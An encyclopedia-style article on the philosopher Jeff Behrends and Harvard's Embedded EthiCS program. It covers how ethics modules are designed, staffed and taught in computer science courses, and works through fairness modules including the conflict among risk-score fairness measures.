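# Jeff Behrends on designing ethics modules for computer science courses

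## Jeff Behrends, Embedded EthiCS and the aim of teaching ethical reasoning

Jeff Behrends is a philosopher at Harvard University who works on the ethics of computing and on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. He formerly co-directed Embedded EthiCS, a Harvard program that places philosophers in existing computer science courses to teach ethics modules. Each module takes one or two class meetings and addresses an ethical question that the course's technical material raises, usually through a reading, an activity and an assignment. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist who pioneered work on how machines handle human language, and the philosopher Alison Simmons founded the program in spring 2017. Behrends wrote most of his published explanations of the program with co-authors, among them Grosz, Simmons and a team at Northeastern University.

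Behrends earned his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and taught at Illinois State University for three years before joining Harvard in 2016. His metaethical work concerns practical reasons, the considerations that count for or against doing something. According to Harvard Philosophy Department's *Recording Now Available* (2021), by November 2021 he was co-directing Embedded EthiCS and directing Ethics and Technology Initiatives at the university's Safra Center for Ethics. He has since given up both posts. Harvard Philosophy Department's *Jeff Behrends* lists him as Senior Research Scholar and Associate Senior Lecturer on Philosophy, and as a faculty adviser to both efforts. According to University of Toronto's *Pilot program embeds ethics into U of T undergraduate technology courses*, McIlraith and Horton, who started a similar program in Canada, credit him and Grosz with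 helping in its early stages.

### The course that came first

Embedded EthiCS grew out of the course CS 108, "Intelligent Systems: Design and Ethical Challenges", which Grosz first taught in fall 2015. In a keynote summarized in Stanford HAI's *Teaching Responsible Computer Science* (2023), she said she had noticed that Harvard's students learned to write efficient code but not to think about ethics. About 60 students applied for 20 places that first year. In fall 2016, 140 applied for 30 places, according to The Harvard Crimson, though Harvard Magazine's *Confronting pitfalls of machine learning, artificial intelligence* gives 25 places. More than 130 applied in fall 2017, when Behrends taught the course with Grosz.

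Students asked for more courses like it. Grosz told the Crimson that she could not create "a bunch of specialized courses" and concluded that ethics had to go into nearly every course the department already taught. Her argument is about capacity, so it would hold even if a dedicated course taught ethics better.

Her other reason came from a class she described in Harvard Gazette's *Trailblazing initiative marries ethics, tech* (2020). Her students were outraged when they discussed Facebook's 2014 experiment, in which the company covertly altered people's news feeds to see how their emotions would change. Two days later, they worked in groups on a recommender system, software that picks products to show each customer, for an imaginary clothing manufacturer. Grosz asked what information they would need to collect from customers, but no group discussed the ethics of collecting it. When she taught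 the course again, one student had thought of the ethics but kept quiet because "it didn't seem relevant".

This is a teacher's recollection, and the students may simply have answered the question they were given. Grosz's 2023 slides, *Embedded EthiCS*, contain another version of the exercise. It puts students on the "money team" of a social media company that has just signed a fitness client. They must compare two kinds of recommendation algorithm and list five features of a user's profile that the company could use to target the advertisement. The wording doesn't mention ethics, so a student who leaves it out may have forgotten it or may have decided that the teacher wanted something else. Grosz's worry applies in both cases, because a manager who asks for five profile features is unlikely to remind anyone to consider ethics. She also drew on more than one afternoon of teaching. In the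 program's founding paper, *Embedded EthiCS* (2019), which she wrote with Behrends, Simmons and others, the teachers of CS 108 and of a course on privacy say they saw the same lapse repeatedly, even in students who cared about ethics.

Ethics ran all through CS 108, though, and its students still forgot it within two days. If a whole semester did not keep ethics in their minds, it is unclear why one or two meetings in an algorithms course would. The best reply is that being outraged at Facebook is a different activity from designing a recommender, and being good at condemning other people's systems does not prepare anyone to question their own. On that reading, students need practice while they are designing, in as many kinds of design as possible, which is roughly what the program set out to supply.

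### Why many courses instead of one

The 2019 paper calls this approach a distributed pedagogy because it spreads small amounts of ethics teaching across many courses instead of concentrating it in one stand-alone course. The aim is for students to see that ethical issues arise in almost every area of computing, to meet a variety of concrete cases, and to practise reasoning and arguing about them repeatedly. According to the paper, the effects should compound.

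Simmons also said that stand-alone ethics courses "can be great", but that students may infer from them that ethics comes after the "real" work, according to *Embedding ethics in computer science curriculum*, an article from Harvard's engineering school. That inference is harder to draw when an ethics module comes in the middle of a systems course.

The claim that stand-alone ethics courses fail to change how engineers work has less evidence behind it than its frequent repetition suggests. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, describes a growing recognition that such courses "did not reliably transfer" to technical practice, citing the 2019 Harvard paper. That paper had in turn cited a 2014 article on disengagement in engineering education and a workshop summary, published in 2009, on ethics education in science and engineering. Those works may well be right about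 engineers, but they do not compare modules with a good stand-alone course for computer science students.

The practical case is firmer. In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, a study from Northeastern, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues describe obstacles that reinforce one another: the computer science curriculum is notoriously full, its faculty often lack training in ethics and would rather not teach it, and students tend to find required ethics courses irrelevant. A module needs no new course, and it comes with a philosopher, so computer science faculty don't have to teach the ethics themselves.

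A stand-alone course has the advantage of time, as Simmons seems to grant. In an email to Lattman, quoted in *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?* (2023), she described the program as the "scalable" option for a university that could not offer a full set of team-taught seminars. Distributed pedagogy is therefore partly a theory of how people learn and partly a way for a small number of philosophers to teach a large number of students, so the theory alone doesn't explain why the program uses it.

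The theory is that recurring exposure to ethical reasoning "will habituate students to thinking ethically" during technical work. The early evidence is mixed. One study summarized in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) found that several modules in a semester raised students' confidence in their own abilities no more than one module did.

### Three skills

Behrends wrote that a responsible education in computer science should surely give students "some set of ethical knowledge and skills", but that it is hard to say exactly which ones and to design a feasible curriculum to teach them. This comes from the abstract of a talk he gave in Toronto on 9 October 2019, which appears in University of Toronto Computer Science's *Ethics Education in Computer Science*.

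The paper he co-wrote that year answers with three skills:

- identifying and anticipating ethical problems in the development and use of computing technologies;
- reasoning about those problems and possible solutions, alone and with others, using concepts and principles from moral philosophy;
- communicating effectively one's understanding of how to address them.

A module from the pilot, in a course on designing interactive systems, makes the list more concrete. It was about how far software developers must design for people with disabilities. A student who sees that a website's layout shuts out some users has identified a problem, but to reason about it she needs distinctions she probably hadn't learned before the class. The philosopher who taught the module introduced the distinction between the morally obligatory and the supererogatory (good to do, but beyond duty), along with John Rawls's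 principle of fair equality of opportunity and competing models of disability. Students then played developers deciding whether to redesign their company's site even if it meant, for example, working on it in their own time. Finally, in the course's design project, they practiced communicating their reasoning by answering whether they would be obligated to make their own product inclusive if they sold it.

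Huzeyfe Demirtas, who teaches modules at Harvard, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) that some students still tell him "I'm just building a robot here". Teaching students to identify ethical problems responds to that attitude. Grosz also wants graduates to have the confidence to tell colleagues that something is wrong and why, so they need to communicate their views as well as reach correct ones. However, the three skills don't give graduates a motive to use them, and someone who has all three could still build a harmful product because it pays well.

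Behrends has stressed that the reasoning should feel natural to computer science students. He told Harvard SEAS in 2019 that philosophers emphasize rigorous thinking and that their way of solving problems "doesn't look too dissimilar" from some of the methods of computer science. In the same article, Grosz called the change "a challenging mind shift", because computer scientists expect to be able to prove an answer correct. The two remarks are compatible, since programmers are used to breaking a problem into parts, stating assumptions and looking for counterexamples, but not to finishing without a proof.

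Behrends said that "in our dream world", the program's success would lead to better-informed policymakers and to companies that build ethics into every stage of design and into their leadership. Grosz was more guarded a year later, telling the Harvard Gazette that educators can try to teach students to act differently, but that Silicon Valley will be hard to change without a different incentive mechanism. Behrends called tracking graduates into their jobs a "very difficult evaluation problem".

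He has also taken the subject to wider audiences. In November 2021, he appeared on the Harvard panel with the computer scientist James Mickens and the philosopher Trystan Goetze. Harvard VPAL's *Ethical Reasoning for Computer Scientists* (2021) billed it as a close look at how philosophers and computer scientists develop modules together, and the philosophy department has posted a recording. He also gave a podcast interview, Luminary's *Jeff Behrends on ethics*. Its show notes list topics including how ethics differs from morality and how to make ethics cool.

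### Reasoning or rules

Medical students learn rules about consent and confidentiality, so a reader might wonder why computer science students need philosophy instead of rules of their own.

Behrends and six co-authors, five of them from Northeastern, took up the comparison in August 2025 on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. The argument of Basl, Creel and colleagues (2025), in *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics*, runs like this:

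1. Medicine, law and some branches of engineering, such as aviation, have an "ethics ecosystem": specific norms and policies that govern how practitioners deal with ethical issues in their daily work.
2. Ethics teaching in those fields can build on the ecosystem and bring students into it.
3. Most domains of computing have no equivalent.
4. People who design and deploy AI systems nevertheless run into important ethical questions that nobody has settled.
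5. So students will need to reason their way through such questions during their careers, and philosophers are well placed to teach them how.

The co-authors use fairness as an example. Computer scientists have several mathematical measures of whether a system treats groups of people fairly, and these measures can conflict. The co-authors report that many computer scientists would like a procedure for choosing among them, but can also see why none is coming.

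The post is advocacy, written for philosophers by people who have all worked in such programs, and it also presents grants, jobs and enrolments as incentives. Its third premise most needs checking, because computing does have written norms. The Association for Computing Machinery, the field's largest professional society, has a code of ethics and recently revised it for the first time since 1992. The joint curriculum guidelines known as CS2023 treat "Society, Ethics, and the Profession" as a separate knowledge area. Dougherty describes both documents but also shows that universities act on them unevenly. In one survey he cites, 33 percent of 250 programs required a stand-alone course in computing ethics. In another, which also counted ethics taught inside technical courses, 55 percent of 100 American programs had some requirement.

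So the premise holds if "ecosystem" means what its authors say it means. A code of ethics can require an engineer to avoid discrimination, but it doesn't specify which of two incompatible fairness measures she should use. Most programmers will also never have to explain that choice to a licensing board.

Basl and colleagues concede that it would matter if computing acquired such norms. They say the case for philosophy holds "unless and until" much more of computer science develops an ecosystem of its own. But they also hold that philosophical skills help in medicine or law, where practitioners still have to navigate the existing system and handle cases on which it gives no clear guidance. The concession therefore weakens only part of their argument. With settled norms, a course could spend more time on the rules, and someone other than a philosopher could teach many of them, but philosophers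 would still teach the hard cases and the question of whether the rules are any good.

The argument from CS 108 would be just as strong if computing had a detailed professional rulebook. Grosz's students went wrong because they never raised the subject of customer data, not because they lacked a rule about it, and people absorbed in a design task can forget a rule as easily as a principle. If that diagnosis is right, computing students would still need ethics inside their technical courses. The lack of professional norms supports a narrower conclusion, about what to teach there and who should teach it.

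### "No single right answer"

Teachers in these programs often say that ethical problems have no single right answer. Grosz told Harvard Magazine that this is true of most of the challenges her students face, and gave it as her reason for teaching reasoning skills. A sceptical student may take this to mean that they can write anything.

Programmers can readily see why the inference fails, because a programming assignment has many correct solutions and far more that crash. Vance Ricks, who teaches Northeastern's modules, follows "No single right answer" with "But there are lots of wrong answers" in his slides for a 2023 workshop (Ricks (2023), in *Value Analysis Design*). The phrase "several acceptable answers" in the 2019 Harvard paper likewise implies that others are unacceptable. An essay on inclusive design is bad, whichever side it takes, if it gets the facts wrong, ignores the people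 whom the design excludes, or contradicts itself.

The slogan blurs the claim that several answers are equally good with the claim that one answer is best but thoughtful people disagree about which. The Harvard paper contains language that fits both, since it also mentions the "controversial nature" of some ethical problems. A teacher need not choose between them in a single class meeting, because on either view the student must give reasons and answer objections.

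The slogan also doesn't hold for every question. Some questions have an obvious answer, and then the exercise fails. One Harvard student complained to Lattman that you "already know what the correct answer is going to be". Similarly, *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) cites research that describes much current ethics teaching as oriented to compliance, with problems presented as if each had one correct answer, so that students get little chance to form their own ethical perspective. If the reason for teaching reasoning is that ethical questions are open, modules need to use open questions.

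### Many theories or one framework

Harvard and Northeastern agree on nearly all of this but teach differently. Basl and colleagues describe Harvard's program as pluralistic: each module draws on whatever philosophy suits its problem, and students take no required core course. Northeastern builds its modules around one framework, value analysis in design, and its students have usually taken an introductory course on the ethics of technology first. The framework is part of a broader approach called value sensitive design, which academics at the University of Washington developed. Khoury College's *Value Sensitive Design* calls this approach the "unifying foundation" of ethics teaching in Northeastern's computing college.

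In Ricks's procedure, students first identify the stakeholders and then the ethical values at stake for them. They look for trade-offs between these values, decide which values take priority and which "red lines" the design must not cross, and repeat the process when they learn something new. In a robotics course, they apply this to a "carebot", a robot that helps to look after sick or elderly people. A carebot could give care round the clock without getting bored, but it could also deprive patients of human company and collect a great deal of sensitive information. One red line might be "dishonest anthropomorphism", a design that misleads patients by making the robot seem more human than it is.

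The modules aim to counter several mistaken beliefs that Kopec and colleagues often meet in students: that technologies are neutral tools and only users can do wrong with them, that compliance officers will deal with ethics later, that the law settles what is right, and that any moral problem has a technical fix or a formula. Kopec and colleagues say that the framework can contribute to many other approaches to ethical design, and that it conflicts only with those that rest on one of these beliefs.

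The best argument for it comes from the habit hypothesis. If students learn by repetition, repeating the same thing should help, and a student who has listed stakeholders in a robotics course can do it faster in a course on machine learning. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) complains that embedded ethics lacks overarching frameworks to guide decisions across different contexts, which is a much stronger objection to Harvard's program than to Northeastern's. At Harvard a student may meet John Stuart Mill on censorship in one course and Rawls on opportunity in another, connected only by the general practice of noticing a problem and arguing about it.

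Harvard's side can answer that the problems really are different. Whether a social network should suppress false stories depends on the value of free expression, while whether a website must serve blind users depends on what people owe one another even when it burdens them. Listing stakeholders is a useful start on both problems but doesn't resolve either. Ricks acknowledges that his method "presumes" a normative framework, so students need moral reasons from somewhere else when they rank the conflicting values. He also lists the jargon as a weakness and doubts that students will remember the method after a couple of sessions.

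Matthew Kopec, who worked on Northeastern's modules before he became director of Harvard's program, sees another benefit in pluralism. He told the Harvard Gazette in 2025 that students in a Harvard module learn that other people hold different values, and that they have to defend their own, which rarely happens in a computer science classroom. This can also happen with a shared checklist, and Ricks insists that his is "an outlook, not a (rote) algorithm", but a tired student could fill it in without much thought.

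Basl and colleagues, who come from both universities, describe the two designs without ranking them. The choice may depend more on the rest of the curriculum than on philosophy. Northeastern can teach a common vocabulary in its introductory course and use the modules to give students practice with it. A philosopher at Harvard has to assume that some students have never taken an ethics class, and has perhaps an hour to teach them a concept they can use.

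## How a module is designed and taught

Work on a module starts before the semester, when the program pairs a fellow (a philosophy graduate student or postdoctoral researcher) with the professor of a computer science course. Behrends and his co-authors describe the division of labour in the 2019 paper *Embedded EthiCS*. The fellow and the professor choose a topic together. The fellow then prepares and leads the class, writes the assignment and works out how to assess it, while the professor helps with the design and attends the class.

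Philosophers teach the modules mainly because many computer science professors would rather not do it themselves. David Parkes, who teaches algorithmic economics, told Harvard SEAS that he "would have struggled to craft the right ethical questions" about matching markets without the program. Behrends and his co-authors also consider it essential to have someone in class who can answer students' philosophical questions. However, the philosopher may know less computer science than the students, and much of the procedure is meant to address this.

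### Choosing a question and learning the material

Choosing the topic before term gives the fellow time to learn the technical material behind it. The pair look through the course for something that already raises an ethical question. In an undergraduate course on programming languages, students were learning to verify that a program meets its design specifications. In the module, they considered ethical specifications, which would help keep the program's behavior morally acceptable. In Harvard Gazette's *Embedded EthiCS wins $150,000 grant* (2019), the roboticist Radhika Nagpal describes a class that worked on robots for an automated warehouse and then discussed whether engineers are automating the right jobs.

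The technical topic can be much smaller. Cochran (2023), in *Cultivating Moral Imagination with Value Sensitive Design*, describes an exercise about choosing between two ways to store data, written for CS50, Harvard's very large introductory course. A company's voice assistant often fails to recognize its wake word when users have accents, and it also switches on by accident. The fastest fix is to record snippets of users' speech and hire people to review them. Students must decide whether to store the snippets in a linked list, a chain of items that is quick to program but slow to run, or in a trie, a branching structure that takes longer to program but runs faster. According to Cochran's notes, tries are better for privacy because they split speech into syllables, but the extra development time means people with accents wait longer for an assistant that works. Students then say whether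 the ethical considerations changed their technical decision.

The exercise is very closely tied to the course, but it also shows what can go wrong when a philosopher teaches technical material. A trie still contains every phrase in full, so anyone who follows its branches can read the phrases. The privacy advantage is therefore doubtful, and a student who understood that week's lecture might point this out. Behrends and his co-authors found that philosophers need less technical knowledge than many of them expect, but those without a background in computing need money and help to acquire it.

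Students notice when this step fails. One told Lattman that many of the philosophers had "a pretty noticeable gap" in their knowledge of the concepts the class was studying. He remembered a machine learning module as "some philosophy concept" and a flow chart, unrelated to the course. One sign of a well-chosen topic is that the course's ordinary homework can build on it. In CS 120, an algorithms course, the professor Salil Vadhan and his colleagues set a problem in which students modelled some of the module's ideas of fairness mathematically.

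A topic may also suit only some of the students. The CS 290 module reused material that Ellie Lasater-Guttmann had written for CS 181, a machine learning course. According to *Moral and professional responsibility in computing*, the developers wanted a module that would matter to both students of applied computer science and those interested in theory. An earlier version of the module had covered a quite different topic.

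### Planning the class

Next, the fellow writes down the module's goals and the philosophical questions it will address. Both need to be narrow because most modules get only one class meeting. In Dougherty's reading, researchers on ethics integration agree that effective modules are short, usually one session and sometimes less, and that they use the surrounding technical material without displacing it. He proposes a fifteen-minute discussion after the proof that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial question about the behavior of arbitrary programs (Rice's theorem). Students would look for commercial systems whose advertised abilities would require such an algorithm.

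A second meeting would leave time for objections and for students to revise their views, and some students in the pilot surveys wanted more depth. But it would take up another of the professor's lectures. That is a good reason to prefer one meeting, though it has more to do with full syllabuses than with how people learn ethics.

The reading is short too, and some modules have none. Cochran assigned none because CS50 students normally prepare by watching a recorded lecture. Students in an earlier CS50 module, on social media, read an excerpt from an academic chapter and watched a 20-minute video of interviews with experts. Magnani and Kennedy, who describe that module in *Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere*, still recommend going over the reading in class because the activity depends on it.

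A reading assignment can also shape the class discussion. In a climate change module for CS 146 (Embedded EthiCS @ Harvard, 2023), students read a paper about five issues, including past emissions and geoengineering. Before class, they restate each issue as a normative question, one about what people ought to do. Their answers guide the discussion, and the fellow can see in advance who has confused a moral question with a factual one.

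For the class meeting, Behrends and his co-authors recommend short exercises in place of a long lecture, based on studies of ethics education and their own experience. Some lecturing is unavoidable, because students can't apply a distinction nobody has explained to them. In his main CS50 module, Cochran explained a method for identifying the people a design affects, then took students through it in three stages, with less help each time. He first demonstrated it on the release of a new emoji. Small groups then applied it at whiteboards to two projects by former students, and finally each student applied it to their own final project. Students liked the whiteboards, though preparing them took a lot of time.

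### Teaching and grading

The professor's presence matters even though the fellow teaches the module. According to the 2019 paper, students conclude from it that the professor values ethical reasoning and that the module is a core part of the course. The paper also recommends that professors mention ethics at other points in the semester. In CS50 in 2020, the computer science faculty opened the session with a discussion of notorious ethical failures, including Facemash, the site on which Mark Zuckerberg had Harvard students rate each other's looks.

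When Lattman took CS 51, a programming course, in 2023, the professor introduced the ethics class as "a kind of post-exam treat". Attendance was optional in practice, and around 50 of nearly 200 students came.

The fellow also has to teach students who are used to problem sets with one correct answer. Behrends and his co-authors recommend telling students that some ethical problems are controversial, demonstrating good reasoning about such a problem, and then having them practice it. Grading also has to allow for more than one reasonable answer. Magnani and Kennedy gave CS50's graders a rubric with a variety of possible responses, including arguments that a design choice promotes users' opportunity for expression and arguments that the same choice conflicts with it. With such a rubric, graders who have never studied philosophy can give credit for a student's argument on either side.

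The 2019 paper recommends that the assignment count toward the course grade, "however minor" its share. One student told Wang, in *Beyond Embedding Ethics*, that she and many classmates skipped the assignment in CS 121, an introduction to theoretical computer science, because it wasn't graded. Another had written an essay for CS 51 that nobody graded. The 2019 paper leaves open whether the fellow, the course's regular teaching assistants or the students themselves should do the grading.

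Chatbots have since made it easy to produce a short essay without thinking. The Harvard Gazette's 2025 article on the program cites ChatGPT as a reason for new demand but mentions no resulting change to written assignments.

The last step is the repository entry. Its template has fields for the goals, philosophical questions, readings, class agenda, activity, assignment and lessons learned, and a column of marginal notes where the fellow explains the choices. These notes are often the most useful part for another teacher. For example, Magnani and Kennedy suggest that a more advanced class could implement its own design choices as well as imagine them.

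The repository doesn't seem to be a complete record of what the program has taught. Dougherty classified its modules from spring 2017 to fall 2023 and found none in the theory of computing, which for him covers subjects such as automata and computability. But the student who skipped the CS 121 assignment was taking a theory course, and the 2019 paper lists two theoretical computer science courses with modules in fall 2018. Either these courses' modules were never added to the repository or Dougherty's categories left them out.

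### What the Teaching Lab adds

Explore AI Ethics, a directory of teaching resources, describes the program's Teaching Lab as a weekly seminar where fellows develop and refine modules together, discuss teaching problems and research shared topics. Without the lab, a fellow working alone with one professor would have no philosopher to consult and would repeat mistakes that other fellows had already made. In Grosz's 2023 slides, one fellow praises having a computer science expert on hand who will answer "as many questions as you want".

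The lab had less of that expertise at first. In 2019, Grosz won a $150,000 grant from a competition run by Mozilla and other funders, and the program planned to spend part of it on adding computer science postdocs to the lab. Stephen Chong, a computer science professor, expected them to bring "tighter integration of computer science content". A colleague who knows data structures is well placed to catch a mistake like the one about tries, if the fellow brings the exercise to the lab before teaching it.

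The lab is also well suited to coordinating modules across courses. One student in the pilot complained of overlap between two classes. Overlap is still a risk, since both the CS 51 class that Lattman attended and the CS 290 module taught the distinction between backward-looking responsibility (for what has happened) and forward-looking responsibility (for what should happen next). Some repetition is useful if the aim is to form a habit, but a student who hears the same introduction twice spends half a module on material they have already covered.

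### Hours, staff and courses

The 2019 paper puts the professor's contribution at about three hours. If that includes attending a class of an hour or more, it leaves at most two hours for choosing the topic, discussing the plan and arranging the assignment. That is little time for someone who should be "participating fully" in the design. In 2023, Kopec told Wang that closer integration depends on professors' help and that "they just have limited time".

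Fellows do far more work. Each can handle three or four modules a term, working 14 to 20 hours a week, depending on how many modules are new. A 2018 preprint of the paper compared this workload to teaching two discussion sections, the usual job of a philosophy teaching assistant. Over a 13-week term, the workload comes to roughly 45 to 85 hours per module.

At first, graduate students did this work. One developed all four modules in spring 2017, and two covered thirteen courses the following year, ten of them new to the program. But philosophy departments need their graduate students to teach philosophy courses, and the students need that experience, so the program also began to recruit postdocs. Grosz and Simmons still described the modules as the work of graduate students in their March 2019 *Letter to the Editor*. By 2023, according to Grosz's slides, postdocs were delivering the modules.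 Basl and colleagues reported in 2025 that the program had recently employed as many as four full-time postdocs, along with a permanent director.

Published course counts from around 2019 differ, mostly because they cover different periods. In December 2018, the Harvard Department of Philosophy counted 9 courses that fall and expected 12 in the spring. In January 2019, Harvard SEAS reported "more than a dozen", apparently counting every course that had joined so far. The Harvard Crimson reported a dozen in February.

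| Period | Courses with modules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2017 | 4 | *Embedded EthiCS* (2019 paper) |
| Fall 2018 | 9 | Harvard Department of Philosophy |
| Spring 2019 | 12 | The Harvard Crimson |
| Spring 2023 | 11–12 each semester | *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz's slides) |
| 2025 | typically 24 a year | Basl and colleagues |

The program reached its present pace within two years and has roughly kept it since. By spring 2023, it had taught 125 modules in 47 courses, to 9,500 students. Staffing probably explains why the pace hasn't increased, since four postdocs each teaching three modules a term can teach 24 a year. Kopec told the Harvard Gazette in 2025 that Grosz and Simmons once had to work hard to persuade professors to take a module, but that demand now exceeds what the program can supply.

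After a pilot with postdocs, Northeastern's computer science and philosophy departments jointly hired two permanent teaching faculty, who design and teach modules in place of one of their standard courses. Permanent faculty can also keep using the computer science they have learned, whereas postdocs take that knowledge with them when they leave.

### Very large classes

Behrends and his co-authors found that techniques for getting a small class to talk tend to work in larger classes too. CS50 has been a test of this, and its format has changed several times.

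In fall 2020, the course's regular teaching staff led the discussion and the activity after Magnani and Kennedy trained them in a session that included a run-through of the activity. Each small group of students got a different case, but all had to justify their decisions with the same set of democratic rights and opportunities so they could criticize one another's reasoning afterwards. The staff had a plan and a rubric to follow, but they were not the philosophical experts whose presence the 2019 paper calls essential.

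In spring 2022, Cochran spread the teaching over the semester, with four mini-modules leading up to the full one. In the opening week, students learned to consider the ethics of their code as well as its correctness, design and style. Two weeks later, they saw how a compiler, which turns code into a form a machine can run, could secretly add malicious instructions to a programmer's work. Volunteers then formed a line with their eyes shut and steered one another across the room by tapping shoulders, as a lesson in relying on other people's output. That game is only loosely linked to compilers, but the wider plan was sound because it put ethics into work that students had to do anyway. In the design document for their final project, students had to say who might use the project, directly or indirectly, how someone could misuse a feature, and what might change if many people adopted it.

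By 2025, the philosophers and the teaching team had put short explanations and ethics questions into the problem sets because full-group discussion is difficult in such a large class. In a problem set on filtering images and recovering data, students had to explain why someone might need to blur an image, describe a case in which recovering data would violate someone's privacy, and say how to do the work responsibly.

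This format reaches students who would have skipped an optional lecture. They also meet the ethical question while they are programming, which is when Grosz's students had forgotten it. But because students answer alone, they practice noticing a problem and get very little practice defending a view against someone who disagrees.

### Training other universities

By January 2019, experts from more than 20 institutions had attended a workshop at Harvard on how to bring ethics into computer science courses. After hearing about Harvard's program, the philosopher Adam Thompson and the graduate student Colton Harper used a teaching grant to start one at Nebraska, according to University of Nebraska–Lincoln (2023).

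The training has since become more organized. Kopec told the Harvard Gazette that the program can bring teams from other institutions together for one week and give them the tools to start their own programs. Harvard has also used money from the National Science Foundation to help nine members of an alliance of Hispanic-serving institutions pilot ethics programs focused on AI. Kopec recommends modules partly because a university can add them without waiting to hire faculty or approve a new course.

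A week is enough to explain the procedure, but the new program must still find people who can spend dozens of hours on each module. Basl and colleagues warn that it is hard work to choose goals that suit a particular course, learn the relevant computer science and win students over. New programs can borrow from the public repositories at Harvard, Stanford and Toronto. Some universities need less of philosophers' time because a philosopher helps write the module and a member of the computer science staff teaches it, but this brings back the difficulty that led Harvard to put philosophers in the classroom.

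## Three modules in detail: fairness, privacy and content moderation

The program has taught fairness, privacy and content moderation many times, and fellows have handled the same subject in different ways. Behrends's colleagues wrote all the modules described here, but he co-wrote the 2019 paper that describes the pilot modules on fairness and content moderation.

### Fairness: the pilot version

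CS 181, Machine Learning, teaches students to build systems that make predictions from past data. Kate Vredenburgh, then a philosophy PhD student, wrote its module for the pilot in the 2017–18 academic year. The module covered how such systems can discriminate and what their designers can do about it. In the case Harvard SEAS describes, an algorithm predicts which applicants will succeed in sales jobs at a major retailer and recommends fewer African American than white applicants.

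American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a rule disadvantages one group even though it doesn't mention the characteristic. The retailer's algorithm can have a disparate impact without any data on race, because it uses whatever data predicts sales, and some of that data will be correlated with race.

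Whether this is wrong depends on what makes discrimination wrong. The module used the two theories that Barocas and Selbst (2016) describe in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* as underlying antidiscrimination law. Under the anticlassification theory, discrimination is wrong because it sorts people by race or sex at all, while under the antisubordination theory, it is wrong because it keeps a disadvantaged group down. According to *Embedded EthiCS*, the employer had a sound business reason for its procedure, but the outcome was also a product of historical injustice. The employer therefore tends to be blameless under the first theory, but the second gives grounds for condemning it.

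Students then applied the distinction to COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. For the assignment, they imagined themselves as software engineers at the Department of Labor. They had to design a hiring algorithm that reduced disparate impact and still produced good outcomes in the labor market, and defend their choices.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

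The COMPAS dispute led to a mathematical result that the pilot module also covered. Journalists had found that the tool was more likely to overrate the risk of Black defendants and to underrate that of white ones. Other analysts replied that a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that both sides could be right. They defined three conditions that a fair risk score might be expected to meet:

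- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.6, 60 percent are in fact rearrested, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who will not be rearrested get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who will be rearrested get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate, the share of people who will be rearrested.

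An invented example shows the conflict. Two groups have 100 members each, and the tool gives everyone a score of either 0.6 or 0.1.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who will be rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| People scored 0.6 (of whom rearrested) | 80 (48) | 20 (12) |
| People scored 0.1 (of whom rearrested) | 20 (2) | 80 (8) |
| Average score of those not rearrested | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Average score of those rearrested | 0.58 | 0.40 |

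The score is calibrated because, in both groups, 60 percent of people scored 0.6 are rearrested (48 of 80 in Group 1 and 12 of 20 in Group 2), as are 10 percent of those scored 0.1. But among people who are not rearrested, the average score is nearly three times as high in Group 1 as in Group 2.

Changing the scores would not fix this unless the tool made no mistakes. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of people in it who will be rearrested. Suppose balance also holds, so that in both groups the average score is *x* for people who will not be rearrested and *y* for people who will. Calibration then requires 50*x* + 50*y* = 50 in Group 1 and 80*x* + 20*y* = 20 in Group 2. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the tool is always right. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and imperfect scores could satisfy them.

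A designer could give up calibration to get balance. If she left Group 1's scores unchanged and raised Group 2's from 0.6 to about 0.71 and from 0.1 to about 0.39, the averages would match. But 80 people with a one-in-ten chance of rearrest would then score 0.39, and a judge who knew this would have reason to interpret the same score differently for each group. The designer would also be scoring people by their group, which looks a lot like disparate treatment.

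The theorem doesn't settle which unfairness is worse, so somebody has to decide. The answer may well depend on what the score is for. If a high score keeps people in jail, the harmless members of Group 1 have a serious grievance about their high average score. If a high score brings extra medical care, the sick members of Group 2 have the most to complain about, because the score underrates their need. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. They also prove that even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to human judges' estimates of risk as much as to software.

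### Fairness: from theories to design choices

Lyndal Grant taught a new version in spring 2021, which opened with a puzzle before any theory. In the puzzle, the age at which people start programming is strongly correlated with later success as a Google engineer, and boys on average start earlier than girls. Students discussed in groups of two or three whether it would be discriminatory, illegal or unfair for Google to consider that age in hiring. They had already read two sections of Barocas and Selbst's article, so they could say something about the law.

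The second half of the class was about the difference between accuracy and fairness. As Grant notes in *Discrimination*, students may assume that discrimination is bad only because it rests on inaccurate predictions. Her counterexample is a workplace so hostile to minority employees that they perform worse there. A recruiting tool that predicts this will be accurate, but using it to reject minority applicants still seems unfair, because the employer's own conduct explains the poor performance. The example is good for programmers because better data would not remove the problem.

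For the assignment, students read an article about which urban neighborhoods Amazon had chosen for same-day delivery and argued about whether the selection process was wrongfully discriminatory. They also had to describe a case in which treating people according to their social group seems acceptable even though it disadvantages one group. Grant noted that the slogan "garbage in, garbage out" worked well as a frame because the class could discuss several things it might mean.

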